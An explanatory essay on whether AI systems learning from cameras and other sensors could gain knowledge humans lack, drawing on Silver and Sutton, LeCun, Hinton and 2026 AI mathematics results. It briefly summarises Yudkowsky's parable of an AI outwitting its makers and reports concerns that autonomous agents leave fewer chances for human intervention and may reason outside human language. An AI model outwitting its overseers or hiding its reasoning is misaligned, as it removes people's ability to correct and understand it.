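# What AI systems could learn from sensors and cameras that humans do not know, and the risks

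## What counts as knowledge from sensors that humans do not have?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text that people wrote. Others learn from sensor data, which are measurements of the physical world made by instruments such as cameras, microphones, radio receivers and heart monitors. Robotics, medical imaging and weather forecasting all depend on sensor data, and several new companies are building AI meant to learn how physical surroundings behave. Instruments can register things that nobody has ever described, so a system that learns from their data might learn things that nobody knows.

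Here, a machine knows something if it holds information that lets it predict or act correctly. It need not be aware or able to explain what it knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the chess program AlphaZero, uses a similar definition, in which information counts as knowledge if it helps to solve a task.

### Learning by prediction and by reward

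Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when a model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, and nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

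Models that learn from text are usually trained to predict the next word. The model gives every possible word a probability, and its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training favors learning anything that lowers the average penalty, whether it is grammar, geography or the habits of a particular author.

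An AI model can process measurements in place of words once they are lists of numbers. A camera frame is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue light. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduce every frame to 224 by 224 pixels, and in one version of their system they cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each frame then has 256 patches of 588 numbers, or about 150,000 numbers in total, and the model handles a patch much as it handles a word. The penalty for a wrong prediction differs from the one used for words, because for images the program squares the difference between the predicted numbers and the correct ones.

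An electrocardiogram measures small voltages through electrodes on the skin, commonly 500 times a second, so a ten-second recording from the usual twelve channels contains 60,000 numbers. A model can learn from these numbers by filling in a stretch that the developers have hidden, or by predicting a label, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Because a diagnosis is a human judgement, a model trained to predict it partly learns what doctors think.

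The other main way to train a model is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes the method in its account of a lecture by Richard Sutton, one of the field's pioneers. The program finds out by trial which actions bring the most reward, without being told which to take. Training favours behaviour that makes the expected total *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … large, where each *r* is the reward at one step.

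The reward used to train a model often comes from a person who reads its answer and scores it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast this with a grounded reward, which comes from measured consequences in the world. An expert who scores a cake recipe on paper is judging it in advance, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, even though that signal also comes from a human. A health assistant's grounded reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity.

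### What text leaves out, and what instruments leave out

Models trained on text learn only from what somebody noticed, thought worth mentioning and put into words. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) discuss the resulting distortion, called reporting bias, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. The phrase "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to write about. People who caption a photograph from a stadium write that they are at the game and do not count the 37 spectators behind the field. Nobody who captions a picture of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will come down. Kamath and colleagues trace these gaps to the conversational norm of giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Larger collections of text by the same kind of writer have the same gaps.

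A camera at the stadium records all 37 spectators, their positions and the falling ball, whether or not anyone cares about them. It records them as continuous quantities. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann contrasts such quantities with the discrete units of text. But the numbers come without an interpretation, so nothing in the 150,000 values marks some of them as a person.

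Instruments also record only part of reality, because somebody decided where to point the camera, which wavelengths it would register and how often it would take a picture. Tong and colleagues use video at one frame per second, so a blink can fall between two frames, and shrinking each frame to 224 pixels across makes small print unreadable. They fairly describe text as "a lossy compression of reality", but the description also applies to their video. Researchers at MIT, whose work Quanta Magazine has covered, borrow Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In their version, every stream of data, whether words or pictures, is a shadow of the same world.

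*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text may make other kinds of data redundant, on the premise that language already contains the part of the world that is relevant to humans. This premise is plausible for things that people have had reason to discuss, but much less plausible for things that nobody has noticed, which are the subject of this section.

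### Four kinds of knowledge

The phrase "beyond human knowledge" can refer to a pattern, a law, a particular fact or a tacit skill. The distinction matters because a person would check each one differently.

A pattern is a regularity in data that allows prediction, whether or not anyone can explain it. Suppose a refrigerator's hum rises slightly in pitch a week before the motor fails, and no owner or repairer has noticed. A learning system with a microphone could detect this. To check it, a person would have the system write down forecasts for refrigerators it has never recorded, then wait and count the hits and false alarms. Testing on new refrigerators is necessary because the system may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. If all the failing refrigerators in the training data were recorded in one repair shop, the system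 might have learned to recognize the shop's echo instead of a sign of motor failure.

A law is a compact general rule that explains many patterns and holds in situations not yet observed. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) contrasts Johannes Kepler's rules, which accurately predicted where the planets would appear, with Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which did the same and also applied to cannonballs, tides and satellites.

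Cooling tea shows the same difference. The gap between the tea's temperature and the room's shrinks by roughly the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. Tea at 80°C in a room at 20°C starts with a gap of 60 degrees. If the gap halves every twenty minutes, the tea is at 50°C after twenty minutes and 35°C after forty. Somebody who had only measured tea in that kitchen could memorise those figures and predict well there, but could not use them to predict how tea cools on a balcony at 0°C. With the law, they could predict 40°C after twenty minutes and 20°C after forty, provided that the cup is the same and the air is still. An unknown law would be a rule of this sort that nobody has yet stated. One could check it by measuring a case unlike the training data, where the rule and the memorised figures give different predictions.

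A particular fact is a truth about one person, place or moment, such as which of the neighbours' cars scraped the gatepost last night. There may be no record of it, but anyone standing at the gate would have known it. A camera can capture such a fact directly, and a system might infer it from less direct evidence, such as a sound recording. A person can then check the answer against independent evidence, such as paint on a bumper. Many past events leave no independent evidence, so a person can only test the system on similar events whose answers are known, and trust it as far as those results justify.

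A tacit skill is practical know-how that people have but have not written down. In Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. People manage all this without thinking about it, and few could put it into instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized this by saying that we can know more than we can tell. To test whether a robot has learned the skill, a person could give it unfamiliar mugs, some full and some empty, and count the spills. Of the four kinds of knowledge, tacit skill has the weakest claim to lie beyond human knowledge, because people can already do what the robot learns to do.

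Evidence that sensors can provide one kind of knowledge is not evidence that they can provide another. Every night a doorbell camera captures particular facts that nobody has recorded, but that is no reason to think its footage could reveal a law of nature.

### Three senses of "beyond human"

People often confuse three claims about what humans do not know. The first, that no human knows something, is about the present and may stop being true as soon as somebody looks. The second, that no human could perceive it unaided, is about eyes and ears, which miss ultraviolet light, radio waves, very high sounds and very slow changes. The third, that no human could understand it if told, is a far stronger claim about the limits of human minds. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, nobody can see a fracture inside a leg unaided, but after an X-ray the doctor and the patient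 both know about it. Probably nobody knows how many bricks are in the wall of a given house, but anybody could count them.

Schut and colleagues distinguish what humans already know from what they could learn to understand. They write *H* for what humans know, *M* for what a machine knows, and *M − H* for what only the machine knows. Some of what is in *M − H* may still be teachable. To test whether an idea is, they have a person study examples of it and then try to use it on new problems. Success shows that humans can grasp the idea. Failure is weaker evidence that they can't, because the examples may have been poor or the right vocabulary may not exist yet, so it is very hard to establish that no human could understand an idea.

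It is easier to demonstrate a milder condition, in which a network stores a rule across millions of weights that people can read individually, but nobody can state the rule. People can still test the network's forecasts, as with the refrigerators. Those tests would give them good reason to rely on the system in familiar conditions, but little basis for guessing where it will fail. A system may also have latent knowledge, which is information that it uses internally but does not report, so a failure to report something does not show that the system lacks the information.

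### Observation, intervention and the gaps in the data

Passive observation is learning from recorded data without influencing what is recorded. Intervention is changing something in the world and measuring what happens next, as in an experiment.

In a hypothetical home, half the days are frosty. On frosty days the living room is at 13°C with the radiator off and 17°C with it on. On mild days it is at 20°C with the radiator off and 24°C with it on. The residents turn the radiator on only when there is frost, and a sensor logs the temperature once a day. The log therefore shows 17°C on days with the radiator on and 20°C on days with it off, so the radiator appears to cool the room by three degrees. If the residents instead tossed a coin each morning to decide, the average would be 20.5°C with the radiator on and 16.5°C with it off, which shows that the radiator warms the room by four degrees.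 The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the average temperature given that the radiator is on, E[*T* | on], which is 17°C here, from the average if somebody turns it on regardless of the weather, E[*T* | do(on)], which is 20.5°C.

A system could learn the radiator's effect from passive observation if the residents sometimes forgot to turn it on and the log included the weather, because it could then compare frosty days with and without heating. Readings every minute would also help, because they would show the temperature climbing each time the radiator was switched on. In those cases the effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data could in principle distinguish it from other possible effects. With one reading a day and residents who never forget, the log is consistent with both a radiator that warms the room and one that does nothing, and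 another thousand days of readings would not settle the matter.

Reinforcement learning inherently involves intervention. Amii's *Reinforcement Learning (RL)*, an introduction from a Canadian research institute, contrasts reliance on ready-made datasets with a model that generates its own data by interacting with the world. However, that world may be a board game or a simulator, and a program that experiments in a simulator learns about the simulator, not directly about the physical world.

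A world model is a learned internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Fortune, says the point of such a model is to let an agent predict the results of its own actions. In Silver and Sutton's example, a health assistant predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep would change if it recommended a gym, so it can compare recommendations before making one. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) adds counterfactual reasoning, which means working out how things would have turned out if someone had acted differently.

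Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the start-up World Labs, complains that people use the term "world model" loosely, applying it both to a video generator whose flames are physically impossible and to a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the point that matters most here, which is that a plausible predicted future does not establish that a model has captured the effects of actions. For example, a model that learned from the radiator log would predict the living room's temperature accurately as long as the residents kept their habits, but it would give bad advice to anyone who asked how to warm the room.

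Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to favour some kinds of explanation over others when the data fit several. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, most people continue with 16, because they favour doubling. The formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4, 8, but its next number is 14. A neural network's biases come from the arrangement of its layers, the training procedure and whatever it learned earlier. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and a ball rolls out at the other end, the footage fits both one ball that kept existing and two balls, one that vanished behind the sofa and one that appeared there. A helpful bias lets a system reach the right explanation from little data, while an unhelpful one leads it to a wrong explanation that fits just as well. More footage corrects the error only if it includes a moment when the two explanations differ, such as when somebody moves the sofa.

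### Two claims to test

The first claim is that AI systems can gain new knowledge from sensors. In a strong version of this claim, Silver and Sutton argue that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, but that agents learning from their own experience could reach them. The evidence needed depends on the kind of knowledge. Sensors can easily record particular facts that nobody has recorded before, but a claim to have found a new law would have to rule out other laws that fit the same data (the problem of identifiability) and show that the result does not just reflect the system's built-in assumptions (the problem of inductive bias).

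The second claim is that this knowledge, or the sensing itself, is dangerous. A discovery might help somebody build a weapon, or might leave the people in charge of a system unable to check its output. Sensing can also do harm without any discovery, when cameras and microphones collect facts about particular people that they would rather keep private. Silver and Sutton accept part of this claim. They expect agents that act on their own for long periods to leave humans fewer opportunities to intervene, and they think moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret, though they also expect some gains in safety. Either claim could be true without the other, since a new pattern in the hum of refrigerators would be harmless knowledge, and a city full of doorbell cameras could threaten many people without adding anything to science.

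## Why might learning from the world take AI beyond what people have written?

Silver and Sutton published their argument in April 2025, when most of the industry was building large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Silver had helped create AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. He and Sutton want AI systems to learn from the world in the way AlphaZero learned from its games.

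### The case against relying on human data

They write that AI developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data in mathematics, coding and science that could improve a strong model. They also write that progress from such data is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurement of the slowdown.

A model trained to imitate people could still draw conclusions that no person has drawn, so it is too strong to object that such a model can at best reproduce what people know, however much text it reads. Suppose one medical paper reports that a certain oil thins the blood, and another, in a different field, reports that people with some disease have unusually thick blood. A model that has read both could suggest the oil as a treatment, even if nobody had ever connected the two papers. Text probably has many such consequences that nobody has noticed. But somebody would still have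 to give patients the oil to find out whether it works, and no text contains the result.

Developers can also have a model write its own training text. Silver and Sutton expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed procedure for doing this, so they want data that improves as the model does. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced 100 million more by testing its attempts with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

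Training on human ratings can also teach an AI system its raters' mistakes. Suppose a system gives advice on pruning apple trees, and an expert who believes in pruning in March rates advice to prune then nine out of ten and advice to prune in July three out of ten. Training on these scores pushes the system towards recommending March, even if trees pruned in July would bear 55 kilograms of fruit instead of 40. A grounded reward, such as the weight of the harvest, would push it towards July. Silver and Sutton conclude that human judgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

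The ceiling is higher than that phrase suggests, because people can often recognize a good answer they could not have produced. Many chess players can see that a combination wins once someone shows it to them, even if they would never have found it themselves. The argument works best for cases like the apple tree, where only the harvest, and not the advice itself, can show that July is better.

A chatbot that answers a question about pruning and then forgets it never learns how the harvest turned out months later. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents, meaning AI systems that take actions, to have a continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years, as animals do. Such an agent would observe through instruments as well as text, and act by running programs, pointing a telescope or moving a robotic arm. Its rewards would be grounded in what happens in its environment. It might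 also stop reasoning in human language, which they think is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of inherited errors by imagining agents trained on human reasoning in earlier periods. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Experts of each period would have approved. Silver and Sutton argue that people got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and that without similar contact with the world, an agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

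But people write down observations as well as explanations, and the observations may contradict the explanations. By 1859 astronomers had published measurements showing that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. A sufficiently able reader could have taken this as a clue that the theory was wrong, and Albert Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. Einstein's theory also predicted how far starlight bends near the Sun, but astronomers had to photograph the 1919 solar eclipse to test that, because no existing record could. Text can therefore suggest a better theory, but testing one often takes new measurements.

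### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a young child takes in far more data through sight than a large language model gets from text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives his figures from 2024. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, 58 times as much as the text.

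LeCun has since changed both estimates. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he estimates that the optic nerve carries one million bytes a second and that the text totals 10¹⁴ bytes.

| | 2024 interview | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train a large model | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 million bytes a second | 1 million bytes a second |
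| Data from 16,000 waking hours | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's data divided by the model's | 58 | 0.58 |

The ratio of the child's data to the model's has fallen a hundredfold, and on the revised figures the child has taken in somewhat less than the model. LeCun rounds the child's total up to 10¹⁴ bytes and, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, describes the two amounts as about the same. He concludes from both sets of figures that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, so his conclusion cannot depend much on the ratio.

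Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A camera that records a blank wall at one frame a second, with about 150,000 numbers per frame, produces 13 billion numbers a day, nearly all of which repeat the first frame. The sentence "The Earth and the other planets go round the Sun" takes up only 48 bytes, but astronomers needed centuries of observation to arrive at it. A model that reads the sentence gets the benefit of work it would have to repeat if it learned by watching the night sky.

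LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but replies that it is also dense with information about how the world works. He has a point, because a system can learn to predict only if its data contain regularities, and every regularity is a kind of redundancy. But a child learns much less about gravity from the thousandth falling spoon than from the first few, even though a byte count gives them all equal weight.

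Comparing words supports LeCun's argument better than comparing bytes, as he does. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately uses a high estimate of the words a child hears in four years, about 105 million, based on 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The language model in LeCun's 2024 example was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens. Children learn to talk from so little language that something else must help them. Sight may help, but it isn't necessary, since children born blind also learn to talk. Evolution may have given all children helpful inductive biases, and children also learn by acting. LeCun himself describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch them fall. They choose what to drop, which a count of the bytes reaching their eyes leaves out.

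Machines have also had trouble learning from video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, LeCun recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years in the hope that a system would learn how the world works, but the same approach succeeded with text instead. Video is difficult because much of it is unpredictable. Suppose a ball balances on a ridge and is equally likely to roll left or right. The brightness at a spot on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it does not. If a model predicts brightness *q* and is scored by squared error, its average penalty is ½(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*², which is smallest when *q* is ½. The model therefore predicts a faint grey ball on both sides, although the real ball only ever goes to one. A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every possible word, but nobody knows how to do the same for every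 possible video frame.

LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers, and another network predicts the next list instead of the next frame. The list can leave out how each leaf flutters and keep the path of the ball. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The two networks train together, and the designers have to stop the encoder from producing the same list for every frame, which would make prediction easy but useless. The encoder could also discard a faint but important signal along with the noise, so people using it to look for unknown patterns could miss them.

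### Pooling what many copies have seen

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that digital systems are better than people at sharing what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he points out that thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in three copies of a network. After training on its own data, one copy would raise the weight by 0.06, another would leave it unchanged, and the third would lower it by 0.03. The average change is +0.01, so all three copies set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight. In general, *n* copies replace each weight *w* with *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*, where each Δ is one copy's proposed change. If the copies start each round with the same weights, take one small step and use equal amounts of data, the result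 is the same as if one network had taken that step using all the data. If they train separately for longer before averaging, the results match only approximately.

People cannot do this and have to use language instead, because every brain is wired differently and the connection strengths from one would be useless in another. The lecture notes *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation* give Hinton's estimate that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while networks can share trillions of bits each time they synchronize. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits. This comparison has the same weakness as LeCun's, since a trillion bits of weight changes may contain far less than a trillion bits of knowledge.

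Hinton's examples were chatbots, but his argument matters for sensors too, because they could record many examples of events that each person rarely encounters. If a refrigerator motor fails about once in fifteen years, its owner will hear only a few failures in a lifetime. Microphones in a million kitchens would record about 180 failures a day, and a network that pooled the recordings could learn a warning sound that no single person hears often enough to notice.

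Pooling does not help when every copy misses the same things. A thousand radiator logs from homes with the same strict habits are no better than one, and a log from a single household that sometimes forgets those habits could add more than all of them. The advantage Hinton describes therefore depends on how much the copies' experiences differ, as well as on how many copies there are.

LeCun has a plan called Tapestry for pooling what models learn from separate data. According to The Next Web, countries, universities and companies would each train a model on their own data and send only its weights to a central server, which would average them. The shared model could learn from private data that the data's owners would never publish.

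### New mathematics without sensors

Mathematics is the obvious place to test whether AI systems can find new knowledge by reasoning alone, without contact with the physical world. Several companies reported new mathematical results in 2026. In May OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and it later released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

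The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

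Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. People have to check the rest, and they soon found the work difficult. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He judged only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but also expects some serious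 errors.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. This is not good evidence that the ideas are beyond human understanding, because bad writing can also make a paper unintelligible.

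A Lean check shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions as both are written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that the Lean version means the same as the paper. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different proof.

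OpenAI announced more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a thin needle, from three dimensions to any number of dimensions. Another disproves a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The company dates both proofs to mid-October and says it had formalised each in Lean a day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). A further proof, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

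Despite these doubts, AI probably found a good number of theorems in 2026 that no human knew, and checking them required no camera or laboratory instrument. This counts against the claim that all new knowledge requires sensing. It also weakens Silver and Sutton's statement that existing human data cannot capture new theorems. A theorem follows from its axioms, which people wrote down long ago, so in one sense the text already contained it.

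The results less clearly support Silver and Sutton's positive claim that learning from feedback is the way past human knowledge. AlphaProof is a documented case, because it learned from whether a proof checker accepted its proofs. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company trained its model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model's results depend on such feedback and how much on human mathematics. The source of some of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on Navier–Stokes themselves, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

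The mathematics suggests that Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger as a point about correction than as one about a shortage of data. A proof checker provides very little information, sometimes just a pass or a fail, but it's reliable and a program can use it millions of times. LeCun writes in *Learning Abstractions* that a system can test its own programs and proofs by running them, but that a person has to judge most other outputs. No program can work out from axioms whether an oil helps patients or when to prune an apple tree. Reliable correction in those subjects comes from measurement, which is a better reason to want sensors than the amount of data they produce.

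### Who is betting on the idea

Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants a "superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (quoted in The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Those programs practised in simulated worlds, where mistakes do little harm and the score is exact. Silver and Sutton admit that such methods never moved from closed problems in a simulator to open-ended ones in reality, so the company still has to make them work there. By September 2026 its public news had been about money, recruits and computing power, including a deal for Google's machines (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence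 strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*), none of which shows that the method works outside games.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has reportedly raised $1 billion and is building world models that learn largely from video. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said such models should also use audio and scientific data. He expects the first customers to be industrial firms that want to control factories and engines. So far, he says, AMI's video models can detect when something physically impossible happens on screen. If so, they have learned from video what infants learn by watching the world, which is an achievement for a machine but adds nothing to what people know.

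Periodic Labs comes closest to the experiments that Silver and Sutton describe. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in 2025 to use AI systems and robots to make and test new materials, including superconductors. Its models would learn from the laboratory's own measurements, including those from failed attempts, which scientists seldom publish. The company launched with $300 million in funding but had not yet made a new material. Its data will arrive more slowly than a simulator's, because each sample has to be heated in a furnace and measured.

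## How much could a very capable reasoner infer from a few video frames?

If a system can learn a great deal from very few measurements, it matters less that measurements are slow and costly. The best-known argument that a system could do this comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by today's standards, and stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, timed so that one flicker reaches Earth each second. People treat each flicker as a bit, a 1 or a 0. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and they spend ten years trying to explain it. One theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Another is that it encodes a cellular automaton, in which cells change according to fixed rules.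 A second grid then arrives that fits small movements of the objects but none of the leading automata. The third grid shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to revise their equations substantially. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The story is a parable in which humanity stands for an AI and the aliens stand for its makers, whom the humans eventually outwit. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still rank higher, but adds that the AI might guess Einstein's from a single frame if it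 saw a bent blade of grass.

### What one more bit can rule out

In reply to the objection that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much, Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit but thinks it is very high. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

Suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of *p*. A 1 arrives with probability *p* and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 0, which have a total probability of 1 − *p*. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 1, which have a total probability of *p*. The expected amount of probability eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half. If *p* is 0.01, a 1 would eliminate 99% of the probability, but it is so unlikely that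 the expected amount eliminated is only about 2%.

Twenty bits can single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones if each bit halves the possibilities. A small video frame contains 150,000 numbers of eight bits each, or 1.2 million bits in total. The number of bits is therefore no reason to reject Yudkowsky's claim.

He mentions two other limits that matter more: a repetitive message holds no more information than a compressed version of it, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If a reasoner can already predict a bit with 99% confidence, seeing it provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. Most pixels in a video of a falling apple are at least that predictable after a few frames. The rest may be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to gravity, such as electrical noise in the camera.

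### Weighing every possible explanation

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program that could print out the data as a possible explanation. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit of length halves its weight. As data arrive, the method discards programs whose output doesn't match and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

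Doubling and the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 both fit the earlier numbers 2, 4, 8. If a program for doubling takes 20 bits and one for the formula takes 25, doubling has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. Between these two programs, the odds are then 32 to 1 that the next number is 16 and not 14. If 14 appears, the method discards doubling at once.

If a program *K* bits long generates the data, the method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, because that program starts with this weight and never makes a mistake. The total penalty, measured by −log *p* as for language models, therefore never exceeds 0.69 × *K*, however long the data continue. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the method can give the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times.

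But this guarantee covers only prediction. If two programs print the same data, their relative weights never change, even if one describes a planet and the other a spaceship.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce more output. Its defenders treat it as an ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that it addresses many problems with other accounts of learning from experience. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), however, questions whether the method justifies preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor) and whether it is a suitable ideal for machine learning.

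One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for curved space would shorten general relativity, while one with a command for steady downward motion would shorten a theory that objects simply move that way. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That difference hardly matters with enough varied data, but with three frames it could decide which theory ranks first.

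Real systems also have limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure, as distinct from randomness, such a system can extract from data. Television static, for example, is highly unpredictable but has almost no structure. The measure includes structure whether or not it is useful for a given task, so the wood grain of a table behind the apple could score high without revealing anything about gravity.

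### The falling apple, worked through

Suppose the reasoner already knows that the camera takes 30 frames a second and that each pixel covers 1 mm. Let *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the apple's distances below its starting point in three successive frames, and let *t* be the time between frames. The apple's average speed is (*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*t* in the first interval and (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/*t* in the second. Its acceleration is the change in speed divided by *t*:

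*a* = (*y*₂ − 2*y*₁ + *y*₀)/*t*²

An apple released at the first frame falls 5.4 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. The camera rounds these distances to 5 and 22 mm, so the formula gives 10.8 metres per second squared (m/s²) instead of 9.8. Each position can be wrong by half a millimetre, and *y*₁ counts twice, so the total error can reach 2 mm, which changes the answer by 1.8 m/s². If the positions are 0.2 seconds apart instead, rounding changes the answer by at most 0.05 m/s². A good reasoner could also use the shading along the apple's edge to locate it more precisely, perhaps to a hundredth of a pixel.

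Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. The rounded positions from the first three frames predict a fall of 51 mm by the fourth, and the camera would show 49 mm, a difference within the rounding error.

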